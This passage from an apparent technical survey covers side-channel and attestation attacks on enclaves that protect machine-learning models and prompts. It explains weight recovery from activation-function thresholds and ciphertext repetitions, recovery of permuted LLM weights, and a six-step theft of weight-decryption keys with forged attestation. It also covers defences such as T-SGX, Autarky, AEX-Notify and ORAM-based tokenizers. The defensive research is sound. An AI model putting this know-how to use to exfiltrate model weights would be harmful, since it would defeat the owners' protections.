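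The attack recovers only a set of ratios, because the output would cross zero at the same point if *w* and *b* were both three times as large. The attacker needs other information to find the scale. *CSI Neural Network* criticises this attack for relying on a very special design choice. HuffDuff (2023) continued this line of work with pruned networks on chips designed to skip zeros.

These attacks mainly targeted convolutional networks, the type used for images. Nobody appears to have published an attack that recovers a large language model's weight values from the memory addresses it accesses.

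### Weight values from activation functions

Even when the program multiplies every weight, the activation function can leak information. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through this function, which often uses the exponential function. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, found that the exponential function in Intel's SGX library takes different paths through the code for different inputs. It returns early if the input is above about 88.72, where the result is too large to store, or below about −103.97, where the result is too small. An attacker who single-steps the enclave can tell these cases apart by counting instructions.

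Take a neuron with one input *x*, weight *w* and bias *b*. The attacker searches for the inputs at which the function switches paths and finds 44.11 and −52.235. This gives two equations:

44.11*w* + *b* = 88.72
−52.235*w* + *b* = −103.97

Subtracting them gives 96.345*w* = 192.69, so *w* = 2 and *b* = 0.5. A neuron with *n* inputs has *n* + 1 unknowns, so the attacker needs at least *n* + 1 such equations. Unlike the ratios that Hua, Zhang and Suh recovered, these results include the scale, because the thresholds are not zero.

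Spielman and colleagues attacked a small network in an SGX enclave that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer has 100 neurons and therefore 1,200 secret numbers. With 20 search steps for each, the attack ran the network

12 × 100 × 20 = 24,000 times,

plus some runs for calibration. The average error was 0.008, but the largest was 4.5. Five more steps reduced these to 0.0005 and 0.26, and further steps brought little improvement. The researchers suspect that rounding errors affected neurons with very small weights.

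The weights in deeper layers were much harder to recover, because the attacker can't feed numbers into those layers directly. In a second network, designed to multiply two numbers, the first layer could pass on only values between 0 and 1. The researchers found 35 equations for a second-layer neuron with five unknowns, but couldn't determine the signs needed to solve them.

A language model would be harder still. For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, the same formula gives

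4,097 × 4,096 × 20 ≈ 336 million runs,

and the attacker would have to single-step each one. The users of a language model also send tokens rather than arbitrary numbers, and the model rescales values between layers. Spielman and colleagues expect such rescaling to block their fast search and leave only partial recovery. Their attack is therefore mainly a threat to small models that accept raw numbers, for example from sensors or financial records.

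Whether a model is vulnerable can depend on details that its developer never considered. In TensorFlow Lite's version for small devices, ReLU, a very common activation function, was safe when compiled with the usual settings but leaked when compiled without optimisation. PyTorch's sigmoid function was vulnerable, and its softmax function was safe only if PyTorch detected that the processor supported certain vector instructions. An SGX enclave typically gets this information from the host, so a hostile host could falsify it and make the program use the vulnerable code.

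### Substitute weights from repeated ciphertext

A dense network always writes to the same addresses, but the values it writes depend on its weights. Deterministic encryption reveals when a value repeats. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used such repetitions to build substitutes for networks in AMD's confidential virtual machines.

The useful repetitions come from intermediate results, not from the weights, which the program loads before it starts computing and doesn't write again. ReLU, for example, turns every negative number into zero, so when the program writes two of these zeros in a row to the same address, the ciphertext doesn't change. The attackers record a 1 when this happens and a 0 when the ciphertext changes. They can't work out individual weights from this record and don't try to.

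Instead, the attackers train a hypernetwork, a network that turns the record of ciphertext repetitions into weights for a different and usually simpler network with the same purpose. They first train many networks of their own. With eight classes of images, for instance, they train 28 networks, one for telling apart each pair of classes. They record each network's ciphertext repetitions, use the hypernetwork to generate weights from that record, and adjust the hypernetwork according to how well those weights do the task. Then they give the hypernetwork a record from the victim's network, whose classes were not among those used to train the hypernetwork.

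The table shows some of the results, with ranges covering different tasks and runs. ResNet is a convolutional network, and ViT is a transformer for images.

| Task | Victim | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits, two classes | ResNet | 94–98% | 84–91% |
| Handwritten digits, two classes | ViT, attention layers only | 94–98% | 91–97% |
| Chest X-rays, two classes | ResNet | 90–95% | 86–89% |
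| Small photographs, two classes | ResNet | 90–95% | 78–82% |
| ImageNet photographs, ten classes | ResNet | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| ImageNet photographs, ten classes, 21 substitutes voting | ResNet | 90–95% | 91–94% |

Random guessing would be right half the time with two classes and a tenth of the time with ten, so the substitutes clearly work. It is less clear how closely they copy the victim. On the small photographs, the substitutes for LeNet, another convolutional network, were right 77–83% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to the victim's, the two would agree on about

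0.925 × 0.80 + 0.075 × 0.20 ≈ 76%

of the images. They actually agreed on 79–86%. The substitute may have picked up some of the victim's habits, but some photographs are also simply harder for any network.

An imperfect substitute is still useful. When attackers also had suitable images and trained the substitute further on the victim's answers, they matched the victim's accuracy with about 15% as many queries as the victim had training images. Without the substitute, they needed at least 80% as many. The substitutes also helped attackers guess whether a particular image was in the victim's training data. Their guesses were right 57–66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 67–81% with full access to the victim's weights.

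### How far this is from stealing a language model

Yuan and colleagues consider exact recovery infeasible with this method because the repetitions reflect only some of the weights. This missing information is the main obstacle, since recovered weights don't need to be perfectly precise to be useful. Yuan and colleagues also say that a handful of wrong weights among ten million can make a network useless, but that applies to errors an attacker places deliberately. Small errors spread over all the weights do less harm. As Spielman and colleagues point out, many models remain accurate after developers round their weights to 8 bits.

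The experiments were also much smaller in scale than an attack on a language model would be. The convolutional substitutes had only five or eight layers. For the vision transformer, the attackers recovered only the attention layers and assumed that everything else was public. To copy a network with ten classes, they built a separate yes-or-no substitute for each class and needed at least one run of the victim model per class. A language model chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary. Llama 3.2 has 128,256 tokens, so this method would need 128,256 substitutes that can handle text, and nobody has shown that it works for even one.

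Another reason for caution is that Yuan and colleagues simulated the traces for the convolutional networks, because the recording tool didn't yet support AMD's current firmware. They report that simulated and real traces were identical for the programs they could compare. On AMD's newer processors, the attacker would need an interposer, which records only one memory channel and misses writes that stay in the cache. The attack still worked in simulation when it missed 63 of every 64 writes, but the missed writes were spread over all addresses, unlike those an interposer would miss.

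A developer could disrupt the attack by adding a little random noise to intermediate results before the program stores them. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this, but they expect networks to tolerate the noise, whereas cryptographic code needs exact values.

### Weights that leave the enclave

The fastest recent attack on a language model's protected weights doesn't use a side channel. Forough and colleagues note that an enclave on the CPU can't protect data in an ordinary GPU's memory. Some systems therefore shuffle the weights before sending them to the GPU and keep the secret order in the enclave. To use the GPU for a calculation, the enclave adds random noise *m* to its data, shuffles the result to match the weights, and later subtracts the noise's effect from the GPU's output.

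Calculating that effect for new noise every time would take the enclave as long as doing the original multiplication itself. The systems therefore prepare a small number *K* of noise vectors in advance and mix them:

*m* = *α*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub> + … + *α*<sub>*K*</sub>*m*<sub>*K*</sub>.

The noise can vary in only *K* independent directions, whatever factors *α* the enclave chooses, while the data varies in thousands. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that an attacker can work out these directions from repeated requests and then recover the secret order of the weights. This took about six minutes for one layer of Llama 3 8B, and the paper reports that the attack scales to models with 405 billion weights.

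They assumed that the enclave itself was perfectly secure, so their result is not evidence about page faults or bus taps. It does show the risk of keeping a model's weights outside the protected area to save time.

### Stealing the key

An attacker can avoid the problem of scale by going after the key to the encrypted weight file. A model with 8 billion 2-byte weights contains 128 billion bits, while a typical encryption key has 256. The argument that stolen attestation keys put weights at risk has six steps:

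1. The owner releases the decryption key to any machine that shows valid attestation for an approved program.
2. The attacker obtains an attestation key, as Chuang and colleagues did on an Intel machine.
3. The attacker signs a report that claims to come from the approved program. Chuang and colleagues forged reports in this way.
4. If the owner also requires proof of a protected graphics processor, the attacker borrows it from another computer, as they also did.
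5. The owner's server accepts the reports and sends the decryption key to the attacker's unprotected program. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this with model weights, but the researchers behind WireTap used a forged attestation to obtain the master key of Secret's test network.
6. The attacker decrypts the file and has an exact copy of the model, whatever its size or architecture.

Only the fifth step lacks a direct demonstration, and the experiment on Secret is close to one. The argument is therefore strong when a model's owner accepts every machine with a valid Intel signature. It doesn't show that any particular company's weights are exposed, because companies may check more than the signature.

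An attacker may not need a forged report. Chuang and colleagues also succeeded on Secret by stealing an enclave's own private key. If such a key protects the exchange in which a genuine model server receives its decryption key, an attacker with an interposer could try to steal it too, though nobody appears to have done so.

Several safeguards can stop this attack. A stolen Intel key identifies the machine it came from, so an owner can release weights only to a list of processors in physically secure locations. An attacker would then have to tap one of those processors instead of buying a server and tapping it at home. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists. Proof that ties a graphics processor to one machine would prevent the borrowing in step 4. An owner who knows how many servers should be running could also notice an extra request for the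 key.

These checks work best against outsiders, because the cloud company's staff could still attach an interposer to an approved processor. A model owner who distrusts that company would have to run the model on hardware the owner controls.

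## Defences that deny the attacker a trace

A program's table lookups can't reveal its secrets if nobody can watch them. One group of defences therefore leaves the program's memory accesses unchanged and either hides them from the host or detects that the host is watching and stops the program before the host learns much. Developers don't have to redesign existing software to use these defences, but each one covers only certain ways of watching.

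### Hiding page faults in transactions

The later revision of SGX can report page faults to the enclave, but Shih, Lee and colleagues (2017) found in *T-SGX* that the host can overwrite the report by sending a malformed interrupt straight after the fault. They instead used the hardware transactions in Intel's Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX), which pass a page fault to a handler in the program without notifying the operating system.

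A whole program doesn't fit in one transaction. The processor keeps a transaction's writes in the first-level cache, which held 32 KB on the test machine, and any ordinary interrupt cancels the transaction. T-SGX's compiler therefore cuts the program into short blocks, most of which take less than 3,000 cycles.

The jumps between blocks could still leak information. If one block ends on page 3 and the next starts on page 7, the jump happens outside any transaction and can cause a fault on page 7 that the host sees. T-SGX routes every such jump through a "springboard", a single page that holds all the code between transactions. The host can then see faults on the springboard but not on the program's other pages.

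If the host has removed a page, the block that needs it fails every time. T-SGX ends the program after ten failures in a row. In normal operation, Shih and colleagues never saw more than three. They describe a stricter version that stops at the first page fault and needs the owner's permission for each run, so the host learns at most one page access. But TSX doesn't indicate to the handler whether a fault or an interrupt cancelled the transaction. Ordinary interrupts cancelled hundreds of transactions per second in the tests, so the stricter version isn't practical unless the processor reports the cause.

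Starting and ending a transaction takes about 200 cycles. With the simplest division into blocks, ten small benchmark programs took 11 times as long on average. Merging loops and functions into larger blocks reduced this to 1.5 times. FreeType, Hunspell and libjpeg, the three libraries that Xu and colleagues had attacked, took about 1.4 times as long. Developers need a library's source code to protect it.

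T-SGX hides faults but not the accessed flags in the page tables. *Limitations of traditional side-channel attacks* argues that attacks on the flags still need frequent interrupts to empty the TLB, and that an enclave that uses TSX can detect those interrupts. This argument is only partly convincing, because Wang and colleagues used hyper-threading instead of interrupts. T-SGX also counts only consecutive failures, so a host that interrupts each block once or twice would stay below the limit.

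### Detecting interruptions

An enclave could detect page faults and interrupts by the delay they cause, but SGX enclaves could then get the time only from the operating system. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Privileged Side-Channel Attacks in Shielded Execution with Déjà Vu*, built a clock inside the enclave. A second thread counts in a loop inside TSX transactions, so the host can't pause the clock without cancelling a transaction. The compiler adds checks to the main program that compare the time each path takes with its normal time. If a path takes too long, the program can stop running or replace its keys.

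Déjà Vu detected at least 94% of the interruptions of the main program, and at least 94% of those alarms were correct. For interruptions of the clock, it detected at least 95%, but as few as 78% of the alarms were correct. It typically slowed programs by less than 4% on the benchmark suite that T-SGX slowed by 50%, although the clock also occupies a second processor thread. Its protection is weaker than T-SGX's because it doesn't hide page faults, so the host already has the page number when the alarm goes off. It also requires an honest host to leave the program largely undisturbed, for example by giving it its own processor cores.

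Varys, a defence from 2018, limits how often the host may interrupt an enclave. *Autarky* (Orenbach, Baumann and Silberstein, 2020) reports that Varys runs a second thread beside the program to detect interruptions, keeps attackers off the other half of a hyper-threaded core, and slows programs by 15%. Because attackers cannot share the core, Varys also blocks the hyper-threading attack that T-SGX misses.

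T-SGX and Déjà Vu work only on processors with TSX, and Intel decides which ones have it. Attackers can also use TSX, as Hornetz and colleagues did on recent Intel servers to probe the cache lines of TDX guests.

All such detectors need a threshold. If it is too low, the enclave stops when an honest host is busy, and if it is too high, a patient attacker can stay below it. *On the Challenges of Detecting Side Channel Attacks in SGX* (2022) argues that existing detectors are designed for an attacker who wants as many secret bits as possible, and may miss one who takes fewer. This is a serious weakness for signature schemes like ECDSA, where a few bits per signature can be enough. In *QuanShield*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2023) propose enclaves that destroy themselves when an exception or interrupt occurs, because most of these attacks rely on them. This would let the host shut down the service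 at will, but it can already do that by not running the enclave.

### Enclaves that manage their own pages

T-SGX, Déjà Vu and Varys can't distinguish an attack from an honest host that takes a page away because memory is short. Orenbach and colleagues designed Autarky to solve this by letting the enclave decide which of its sensitive pages leave memory. It requires some small changes to the processor:

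- The processor reports every page fault in the enclave at the same address, so the host learns only that some page was missing.
- The processor refuses to resume the enclave until the enclave's own fault handler has run. The host can no longer restore a page and continue as if nothing had happened.
- The processor uses an enclave's page-table entry only if its accessed and dirty flags are already set. If the host clears a flag to see whether it changes, the enclave's next use of the entry causes a fault that the enclave notices.

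The enclave's handler tracks which pages should be in memory. If one of them is missing, the handler treats this as an attack and stops the enclave. If the enclave released the page itself, the handler requests it back from the host. A host that needs memory can take pages that the enclave has marked as harmless. It can also suspend the enclave and remove all its pages, but it must restore the sensitive ones before the enclave resumes.

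If an enclave fits in memory, it can keep all its pages there and reveal none of them through paging. Orenbach and colleagues estimate that their hardware changes would slow such an enclave by 0.07%, assuming ten extra cycles whenever the processor loads a translation into the TLB. A larger enclave has to request pages from the host, and each request reveals which page the enclave needs. Autarky offers three policies for handling these requests.

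Autarky's most secure policy uses oblivious RAM (ORAM), which hides which page the program needs. ORAM is slow, but Autarky already hides accesses to pages in memory from the host, so the enclave can cache 128 MB of recently used data there and read it without ORAM. Without this cache, a hash-table test ran 232 times slower.

Under the second policy, the enclave groups its pages into clusters and always requests a whole cluster. If a table has 256-byte entries and each cluster has 10 pages, an attacker who has to guess which entry the program wanted will be right with probability

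256 / (10 × 4,096) ≈ 0.6%,

or 1 in 160, if all entries are equally likely. Common words would be easier to guess.

The enclave must always fetch clusters together if they share pages. Suppose one cluster contains pages 1, 2 and 3 and another contains pages 3 and 4. If the first cluster is already in memory and the program needs page 4, fetching only the missing page of the second cluster would reveal the access. In the hash-table test, clusters of 10 pages were about as fast as the cached ORAM. Larger clusters would be slower than the ORAM and still less secure, so clusters are most useful when some pages naturally belong together. For example, a spelling checker can put each dictionary in its own cluster, so that the host learns the language but not the words.

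The third policy works with unmodified programs. The enclave fetches data pages one at a time, as in ordinary paging, but stops if page faults become too frequent. Because it has no trustworthy clock, it measures their frequency against the program's progress, such as the number of network messages received. It also keeps all of a library's code in one cluster, so that attackers can't follow the program from function to function.

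| Policy | What paging reveals | Changes to the program | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORAM with a cache | not which page the program needs | recompile | Memcached 60% slower when 99% of requests went to 1% of the entries |
| Page clusters | which cluster | small changes, or a modified memory allocator | Hunspell with 15 dictionaries fell from 16,000 to 12,800 words per second |
| Rate limit | each data page the enclave fetches | none | 6% slower on average over 14 programs |

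The host can still remove a page and see whether the enclave stops. This reveals little per run, and Orenbach and colleagues assume that users would notice repeated restarts. Their design doesn't cover cache attacks.

The researchers had no processor with the new features, so they measured the overhead on a prototype that remained vulnerable to page-fault attacks, and the protection itself is untested. Their laptop had about 190 MB of usable enclave memory. Intel's current servers offer far more, so many enclaves could use the simplest option and keep everything in memory. They would still need the processor changes, which Intel doesn't appear to have made.

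### Making single-stepping unreliable

Intel changed SGX to counter single-stepping. *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023), by a team that included Intel engineers, combines a new processor feature with software in the enclave. The feature lets the enclave run its own handler after an interrupt, before the program continues. The handler loads what the next instruction needs in advance, which undoes the attacker's attempt to slow that instruction down. The host then can't reliably stop the program after exactly one instruction.

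AEX-Notify helps an enclave only if the enclave's developer includes the handler. It doesn't hide page faults or the state of the caches, and the host can still interrupt the program often, though less precisely. The loss of precision would spoil an attack that counts every instruction, but it wouldn't stop one that needs only the sequence of pages.

Intel put its countermeasure for TDX in the TDX Module, so it covers every guest without any work by developers. TDXploit later defeated it, and Hornetz and colleagues report that Intel plans a fix. They add that TDXploit is slow enough for a simple limit on a program's running time to expose it.

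### Proposals for TDX

Hornetz and colleagues suggest several ways to defend confidential virtual machines against page tracking and cache probing. They have not tested these defences, partly because some require new processors.

One proposal would let a guest switch off page blocking, or at least mark some pages as permanently available. The attack on users' prompts would then no longer work in its present form, because the host relies on page faults from blocked pages to find the tokenizer's table and to tell one lookup from the next. Guests that never move to another server while running would lose little. The TDX Module handles all blocking requests, so Intel could probably add the option without changing the processor, and users could check through attestation that it is active. But cache probes such as MWAIT-Probe, which need no page faults, would still work.

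Two of those probes, Load+Probe and TSX-Probe, work because the processor doesn't cache one location under two encryption keys at once. They would fail if the cache labelled each line with its key as well as its address, because both copies could then coexist. They would also fail if the processor treated every request under the wrong key as a cache miss or rejected it. Either change needs new hardware, and neither would stop Prime+Probe, because the host and the guest would still compete for space in the same cache.

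A monitor inside the guest could also watch the performance counters for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses. It may react too late to stop an attack that needs only one trace, because tokenizing a prompt takes a fraction of a second. It has a much better chance of catching the attacker during the hours spent searching for the tokenizer's table. But the attacker could spread that search over several days if the server keeps running.

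### Why a bus tap gets past these defences

None of these measures changes what the processor sends to memory. If the program reads a table entry that isn't in the caches, the address appears on the bus, even if the access took place inside a transaction or the host could not have blocked the page. Shih and colleagues explicitly exclude the memory bus from the attacks that T-SGX covers. Detectors don't help either, because a passive interposer leaves nothing for them to detect.

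Autarky could even make a bus attack easier. It keeps sensitive pages in memory by design, whereas Lee and colleagues had to modify the SGX driver to do this. The host still chooses the pages' physical locations, so it could arrange them for cache squeezing. The cached version of ORAM relies on Autarky to hide accesses to its 128 MB cache and its bookkeeping from the host, so it reads the cache directly and no longer disguises the bookkeeping accesses. Someone tapping the bus could see both.

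Hornetz and colleagues propose labelling each cache line with its key, but this would leave the bus just as exposed. Their study excludes attacks that need physical access.

### Proving where the machine is

A cloud company can keep interposers out by guarding its buildings and controlling who opens its servers. A remote user can't check whether it does, because ordinary attestation doesn't show where the machine is.

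In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose adding evidence of the machine's location. Their design uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a physical or virtual security chip that records which software a machine has started and signs the record. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its own data centres. The user then receives two signed reports, one traceable to Intel and the other to the cloud company.

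The two reports must come from the same machine. Otherwise, an attacker could run the confidential program on a tapped server at home and rent a cloud server just to supply the TPM's signature, much as Chuang and colleagues borrowed a graphics processor's attestation. The design links the reports using hashes of the guest's firmware, kernel and settings, which both reports contain. It also ties the TPM's signing key to the measured state of the host, so a host that started different software can't use the key.

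Rezabek and colleagues implemented this on TDX servers rented from Google Cloud. They report practical overheads and give a formal proof that the location evidence holds even if the attacker controls the host's software. AMD's SEV-SNP can't yet support the design because it measures a guest only at launch.

If a customer rents the whole physical server, the TPM also helps verify the hypervisor. A user who trusts that version of the hypervisor would have some assurance that it doesn't contain page-tracking code. That assurance is lost if the hypervisor has a flaw that lets an attacker take it over after it starts.

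The proof shows that a machine belongs to a particular cloud company, but it does not show whether anyone has attached something to the machine's memory. Rezabek and colleagues accept this limitation and treat the data centre as a trusted third party. They argue that a cloud company would lose far more from damage to its reputation than it could gain by tapping its own servers.

How much this helps depends on whom the user distrusts. Suppose a small company offers a confidential chatbot on Google's servers. Its customers can learn that the company has no physical access to the machine. An open blockchain network could use the same evidence to exclude home-built servers. But the evidence doesn't protect customers from a bus tap by Google itself, because Google certifies the TPMs and controls the building.

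The argument from reputation is also weaker than it sounds, because it applies to the company, and the person with the interposer might be a bribed technician. Even the company risks its reputation only if someone discovers the attack.

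## Defences that make memory accesses independent of secrets

A developer can also rewrite a program so that its memory accesses don't depend on its secrets. An attacker who records every address then learns nothing about those secrets. This works against page faults, cache probes and bus taps alike, so it covers more kinds of observation than any defence that hides the accesses or detects the attacker. However, the developer has to find every access that depends on a secret, and the rewritten program does more work.

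### What "oblivious" means

Goldreich and Ostrovsky, in *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs*, call a machine oblivious if any two inputs that take it equally long to process also lead to equivalent patterns of memory access. Their paper combines work they presented separately in 1987 and 1990, long before enclaves existed.

More precisely, let *x*<sub>0</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> be two secrets of equal length, and let *T*(*x*) be the trace an attacker can observe when the program processes *x*. If the program makes no random choices, it is oblivious when *T*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) = *T*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) for every such pair. If it does make random choices, the traces may differ from run to run, but no efficient test *D* may tell them apart. That is,

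|Pr[*D*(*T*(*x*<sub>0</sub>)) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*T*(*x*<sub>1</sub>)) = 1]|

must be too small to exploit.

The definition depends on whether *T* records pages or cache lines. In the earlier table of 128,000 entries, entry 100 is on line 36 of its page. To look it up, the program could read line 36 of all 2,000 pages in order and keep only the entry it needs. The page trace would be the same for every entry, so the lookup would be oblivious at page level. An attacker who sees cache lines would see line 36 read on every page and narrow the candidates from 128,000 to 2,000. To be oblivious at cache-line level, the program has to read all 128,000 lines, which is 64 times as many reads. A program that is oblivious at cache-line level is also oblivious at page level, because a cache line's address determines its page.

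A program can run in constant time and still reveal a secret through its memory accesses. The Montgomery ladder, for example, runs in constant time but can leak a key through the pages it visits. A program can also access the same addresses for every secret but take longer for some of them, for instance because the processor divides some numbers faster than others. Constant-time code aims to prevent both leaks, despite its name.

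Shinde and colleagues define a narrower property for page faults. A program is "page-fault oblivious" if its faults reveal nothing that an attacker couldn't also learn, for example from the total running time, if the program ran on an imaginary machine with unlimited memory and no page faults. The definition leaves out caches and timing. It also assumes that the host takes pages away only when a fault occurs and not after a timer interrupt, which became a weak assumption once SGX-Step made precise interrupts practical.

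### Reading the whole table

The simplest oblivious lookup reads every entry and keeps the one it needs. *Oblivious RAM*, a set of lecture slides (Lifshits, 2006), describes a version that also allows writing. For each access, the program goes through the whole memory, re-encrypts every cell, and changes the contents of only the target cell. An observer can't tell which cell was the target or whether its contents changed. A program that makes *t* accesses to a memory of *m* cells then needs *tm* steps.

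Scanning is practical for small tables. The AES table that Hornetz and colleagues attacked fills only 16 cache lines, so an oblivious lookup needs 16 reads instead of one. It is hopeless for a tokenizer. Llama 3.1 has 128,000 vocabulary entries and 280,147 merge rules, which take up at least 6.5 MB at 16 bytes each, and its tokenizer makes about 15.5 lookups per token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it would have to read

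1,000 × 15.5 × 6.5 MB ≈ 100 GB.

### Deterministic multiplexing

A scan hides which data a program reads but not which code it runs. To hide both from a host that watches pages, Shinde and colleagues developed a method they call deterministic multiplexing. They divide the program into blocks of instructions that contain no branches and arrange them in a tree, with a fork wherever a secret decides what happens next. At each level of the tree, the program does the following:

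1. It copies every block that could run at this level to one page, and all the data those blocks might use to another.
2. It selects the correct block and runs it there.
3. It copies all the data back, whether or not it has changed.

The host sees the same copying whatever the secret is, and it can't see what happens within the two pages. If the blocks don't all fit on one page, the program copies the unneeded ones to a single location, each overwriting the last. An attacker who sees only page accesses can't distinguish this from normal copying, but one who sees cache lines could.

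The programmer marks the secret code and data, and a modified compiler makes the program's memory accesses independent of them. Shinde and colleagues tested the compiler on the ten leaking routines they had found in Libgcrypt and OpenSSL. The average overhead was at least 705 times the original running time, mostly because of two routines that the researchers stopped after ten hours. The other eight took about eight times as long as they originally had. Copying accounted for most of the extra time.

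The researchers then removed most of the copying by hand. Lookup tables never change, so the program doesn't need to copy them back, and moving a table to the start of a page can make it fit on fewer pages. For EdDSA, they had the program perform the addition for every key bit and discard the result when the bit was 0. For modular exponentiation, the calculation behind RSA, they arranged the functions on pages so that every execution path crosses page boundaries in the same order. The table shows four of the Libgcrypt routines.

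| Routine | Unprotected | Compiler's version | Optimised by hand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AES | 4.7 ms | 11.4 ms | 4.6 ms |
| Tiger | 2.0 ms | 65.0 ms | 1.8 ms |
| EdDSA | 10.5 s | over 10 hours | 13.6 s |
| Modular exponentiation | 5.3 s | over 10 hours | 5.5 s |

EdDSA had the highest overhead of the ten routines, at 29%. Seven ran faster than the originals because their tables now occupied fewer pages and caused fewer faults.

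These results apply only to programs whose possible paths are about equally long, as they often are in cryptographic code. FreeType, Hunspell and libjpeg don't meet this condition, and Shinde and colleagues report that making these programs' paths equal would slow them unacceptably even before adding the defence. Hardening code by hand can also introduce mistakes, like the one that let Van Bulck and colleagues break Libgcrypt's own hardened EdDSA routine.

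### Square-root ORAM

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) avoids reading a whole table by moving its entries, so that the same lookup accesses a different address each time. Goldreich and Ostrovsky's square-root ORAM is the simplest version. In the usual description, a trusted client has a little private memory and keeps its data on an untrusted server.

For *N* = 128,000 entries, √*N* is about 358. The program adds 358 dummy entries to the table and arranges all 128,358 in a secret random order. It also keeps a stash, a small list with room for 358 entries. A lookup works like this:

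1. The program reads the whole stash.
2. If the entry isn't there, the program reads it from its place in the table. If it is there, the program reads the next unused dummy instead.
3. The program puts the entry in the stash.
4. After 358 lookups, the program empties the stash and rearranges the table in a new secret order.

Suppose the program looks up "the", then "doctor", then "the" again. For each lookup, the attacker sees a full scan of the stash followed by one access to the table. The first two table accesses go to the places where "the" and "doctor" are stored. The third goes to a dummy, because "the" is already in the stash. Between rearrangements, the program never reads the same place in the table twice, so the attacker sees only a series of different random places in the table.

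Rearranging the table is the expensive part, because the program must not reveal which entry goes where. It can use a bitonic sort, which compares pairs of entries in a fixed sequence and writes both back whether or not it has swapped them. With the table padded to 2<sup>17</sup> = 131,072 entries, this takes

65,536 × (17 × 18)/2 ≈ 10 million comparisons,

or about 28,000 per lookup when spread over 358 lookups. Each comparison reads and writes two entries, so a lookup costs about 112,000 accesses on average. That is hardly better than the 128,000 reads of a simple scan. The real advantage of square-root ORAM is that the individual lookups are cheap and nearly all the work comes at predictable times.

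### Tree ORAM

A tree ORAM spreads the work evenly. It stores the table in a binary tree, here with 2<sup>17</sup> = 131,072 leaves. Each node is a bucket that holds up to, say, four entries. Each entry has a randomly chosen leaf and sits somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf. A position map records each entry's leaf.

To look up an entry, the program finds its leaf in the position map and reads all 18 buckets on the path, which hold

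18 × 4 = 72 blocks.

It then gives the entry a new random leaf and writes the path back, placing each entry as far down it as the entry's own leaf allows. Entries that don't fit stay in a small stash. If the program looks up the same entry again, it reads the path to the new leaf, which was chosen independently of the old one. The attacker therefore sees a series of random paths.

Inside an enclave, this scheme leaks because the client has no private memory. The host can watch accesses to the position map and the stash as easily as accesses to the tree. Autarky's processor changes closed this leak for a host that watches pages. If the program read entry 100 of the position map directly, the address would reveal the lookup before the program accessed the tree. The usual solution is to store the position map in a smaller ORAM, whose own position map goes into an even smaller one. If a block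 holds 16 positions, the maps have 8,000, 500 and 32 blocks, and the program can scan the whole of the last map. Each lookup in the table then needs two more tree lookups and a short scan.

### How cheap ORAM can be

Researchers have proved that some overhead is unavoidable. Larsen and Nielsen (2018), in *Yes, There is an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound!*, consider a table of *n* blocks with *r* bits each and a client with *m* bits of private memory. They show that an ORAM must transfer more data than an unprotected program by a factor of at least the order of

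log(*nr*/*m*).

This lower bound is on the order of log *n* unless the private memory is almost as large as the table. The best tree ORAMs match the bound for sufficiently large blocks, so no design can improve on them by more than a constant factor at those block sizes.

The proof considers a long series of reads and writes and splits it in half. If the second half reads back what the program wrote in the first, the ORAM has to access many memory cells that it last accessed during the first half. An attacker could count those accesses, so to hide what the program is reading, the ORAM must make about as many when the second half reads something else. The same argument applies within each half, each quarter and so on. There are about log *n* such levels, and each adds to the average number of memory accesses per operation.

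Goldreich and Ostrovsky had already published a logarithmic bound in 1996, but it covered only schemes that shuffle blocks without encoding them in other ways, and only security against attackers with unlimited computing power. Larsen and Nielsen removed both restrictions, but their proof has conditions of its own:

- The operations arrive one at a time, so the ORAM can't plan ahead.
- The memory only stores and returns data. Some ORAMs beat the bound by having the server calculate as well, which ordinary memory modules can't do.
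- The program writes as well as reads.

A tokenizer meets the first two conditions but not the third, because its tables never change. The proof therefore leaves open whether a method with less overhead exists for tokenizers.

### An oblivious map for Llama's vocabulary

Hornetz and colleagues first considered giving the tokenizer's hash table a secret, random hash function, so that the attacker would no longer know in advance where each entry is. But each entry would still stay in one place, so the attacker could notice repetitions and might be able to work out the arrangement by sending prompts.

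They therefore put Llama 3.2's vocabulary in an existing oblivious map, a data structure that finds entries by name without revealing which one it found. All names must take up the same space, and the longest token has 128 bytes. A limit of 32 bytes would exclude 3,976 tokens, but these made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia text. With a limit of 8 bytes, about 10% would be missing, and the tokenizer would have to build them from shorter pieces.

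The oblivious map took 53 to 369 times as long as an ordinary hash table, depending on this limit. It still took only microseconds per token, which Hornetz and colleagues consider acceptable for short prompts.

*OTRO*, by Lee and colleagues (not the Membuster team), is less favourable. With a tree ORAM, Llama 3.1's tokenizer took 19.3 times as long, so users waited 3.1 times as long on average for the first token of the reply, and up to 5.1 times as long with the smallest model.

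The two results are compatible because lookups that take only microseconds can still cause a large slowdown when the graphics processor is fast. Hornetz and colleagues timed the lookups on a desktop processor without running a model, while Lee and colleagues ran whole prompts through a TDX guest with an H100 graphics processor. A prompt of 2,000 words needs about 35,000 lookups. If each took 5 microseconds, they would add 177 milliseconds, more than doubling the 126 milliseconds the unprotected system took to produce its first token.

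Lee and colleagues also tried running the tokenizer on the graphics processor, where the host can't see the accesses. This took 632 times as long, because joining fragments one after another makes poor use of a processor built to do thousands of similar calculations at once.

### OTRO

Lee and colleagues found that a square-root ORAM slowed the tokenizer by a factor of 114, or 3.6 excluding the time spent rearranging the table. OTRO rearranges the table while nobody is waiting.

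OTRO can keep many copies of the tokenizer's tables, each in its own secret order, because the tokenizer only reads them. If the tables changed, the program would have to apply every change to all the copies. One copy answers a fixed number of lookups, then the next takes over while OTRO rearranges the first in the background. The switch depends only on the number of lookups so far, so it reveals nothing about their content.

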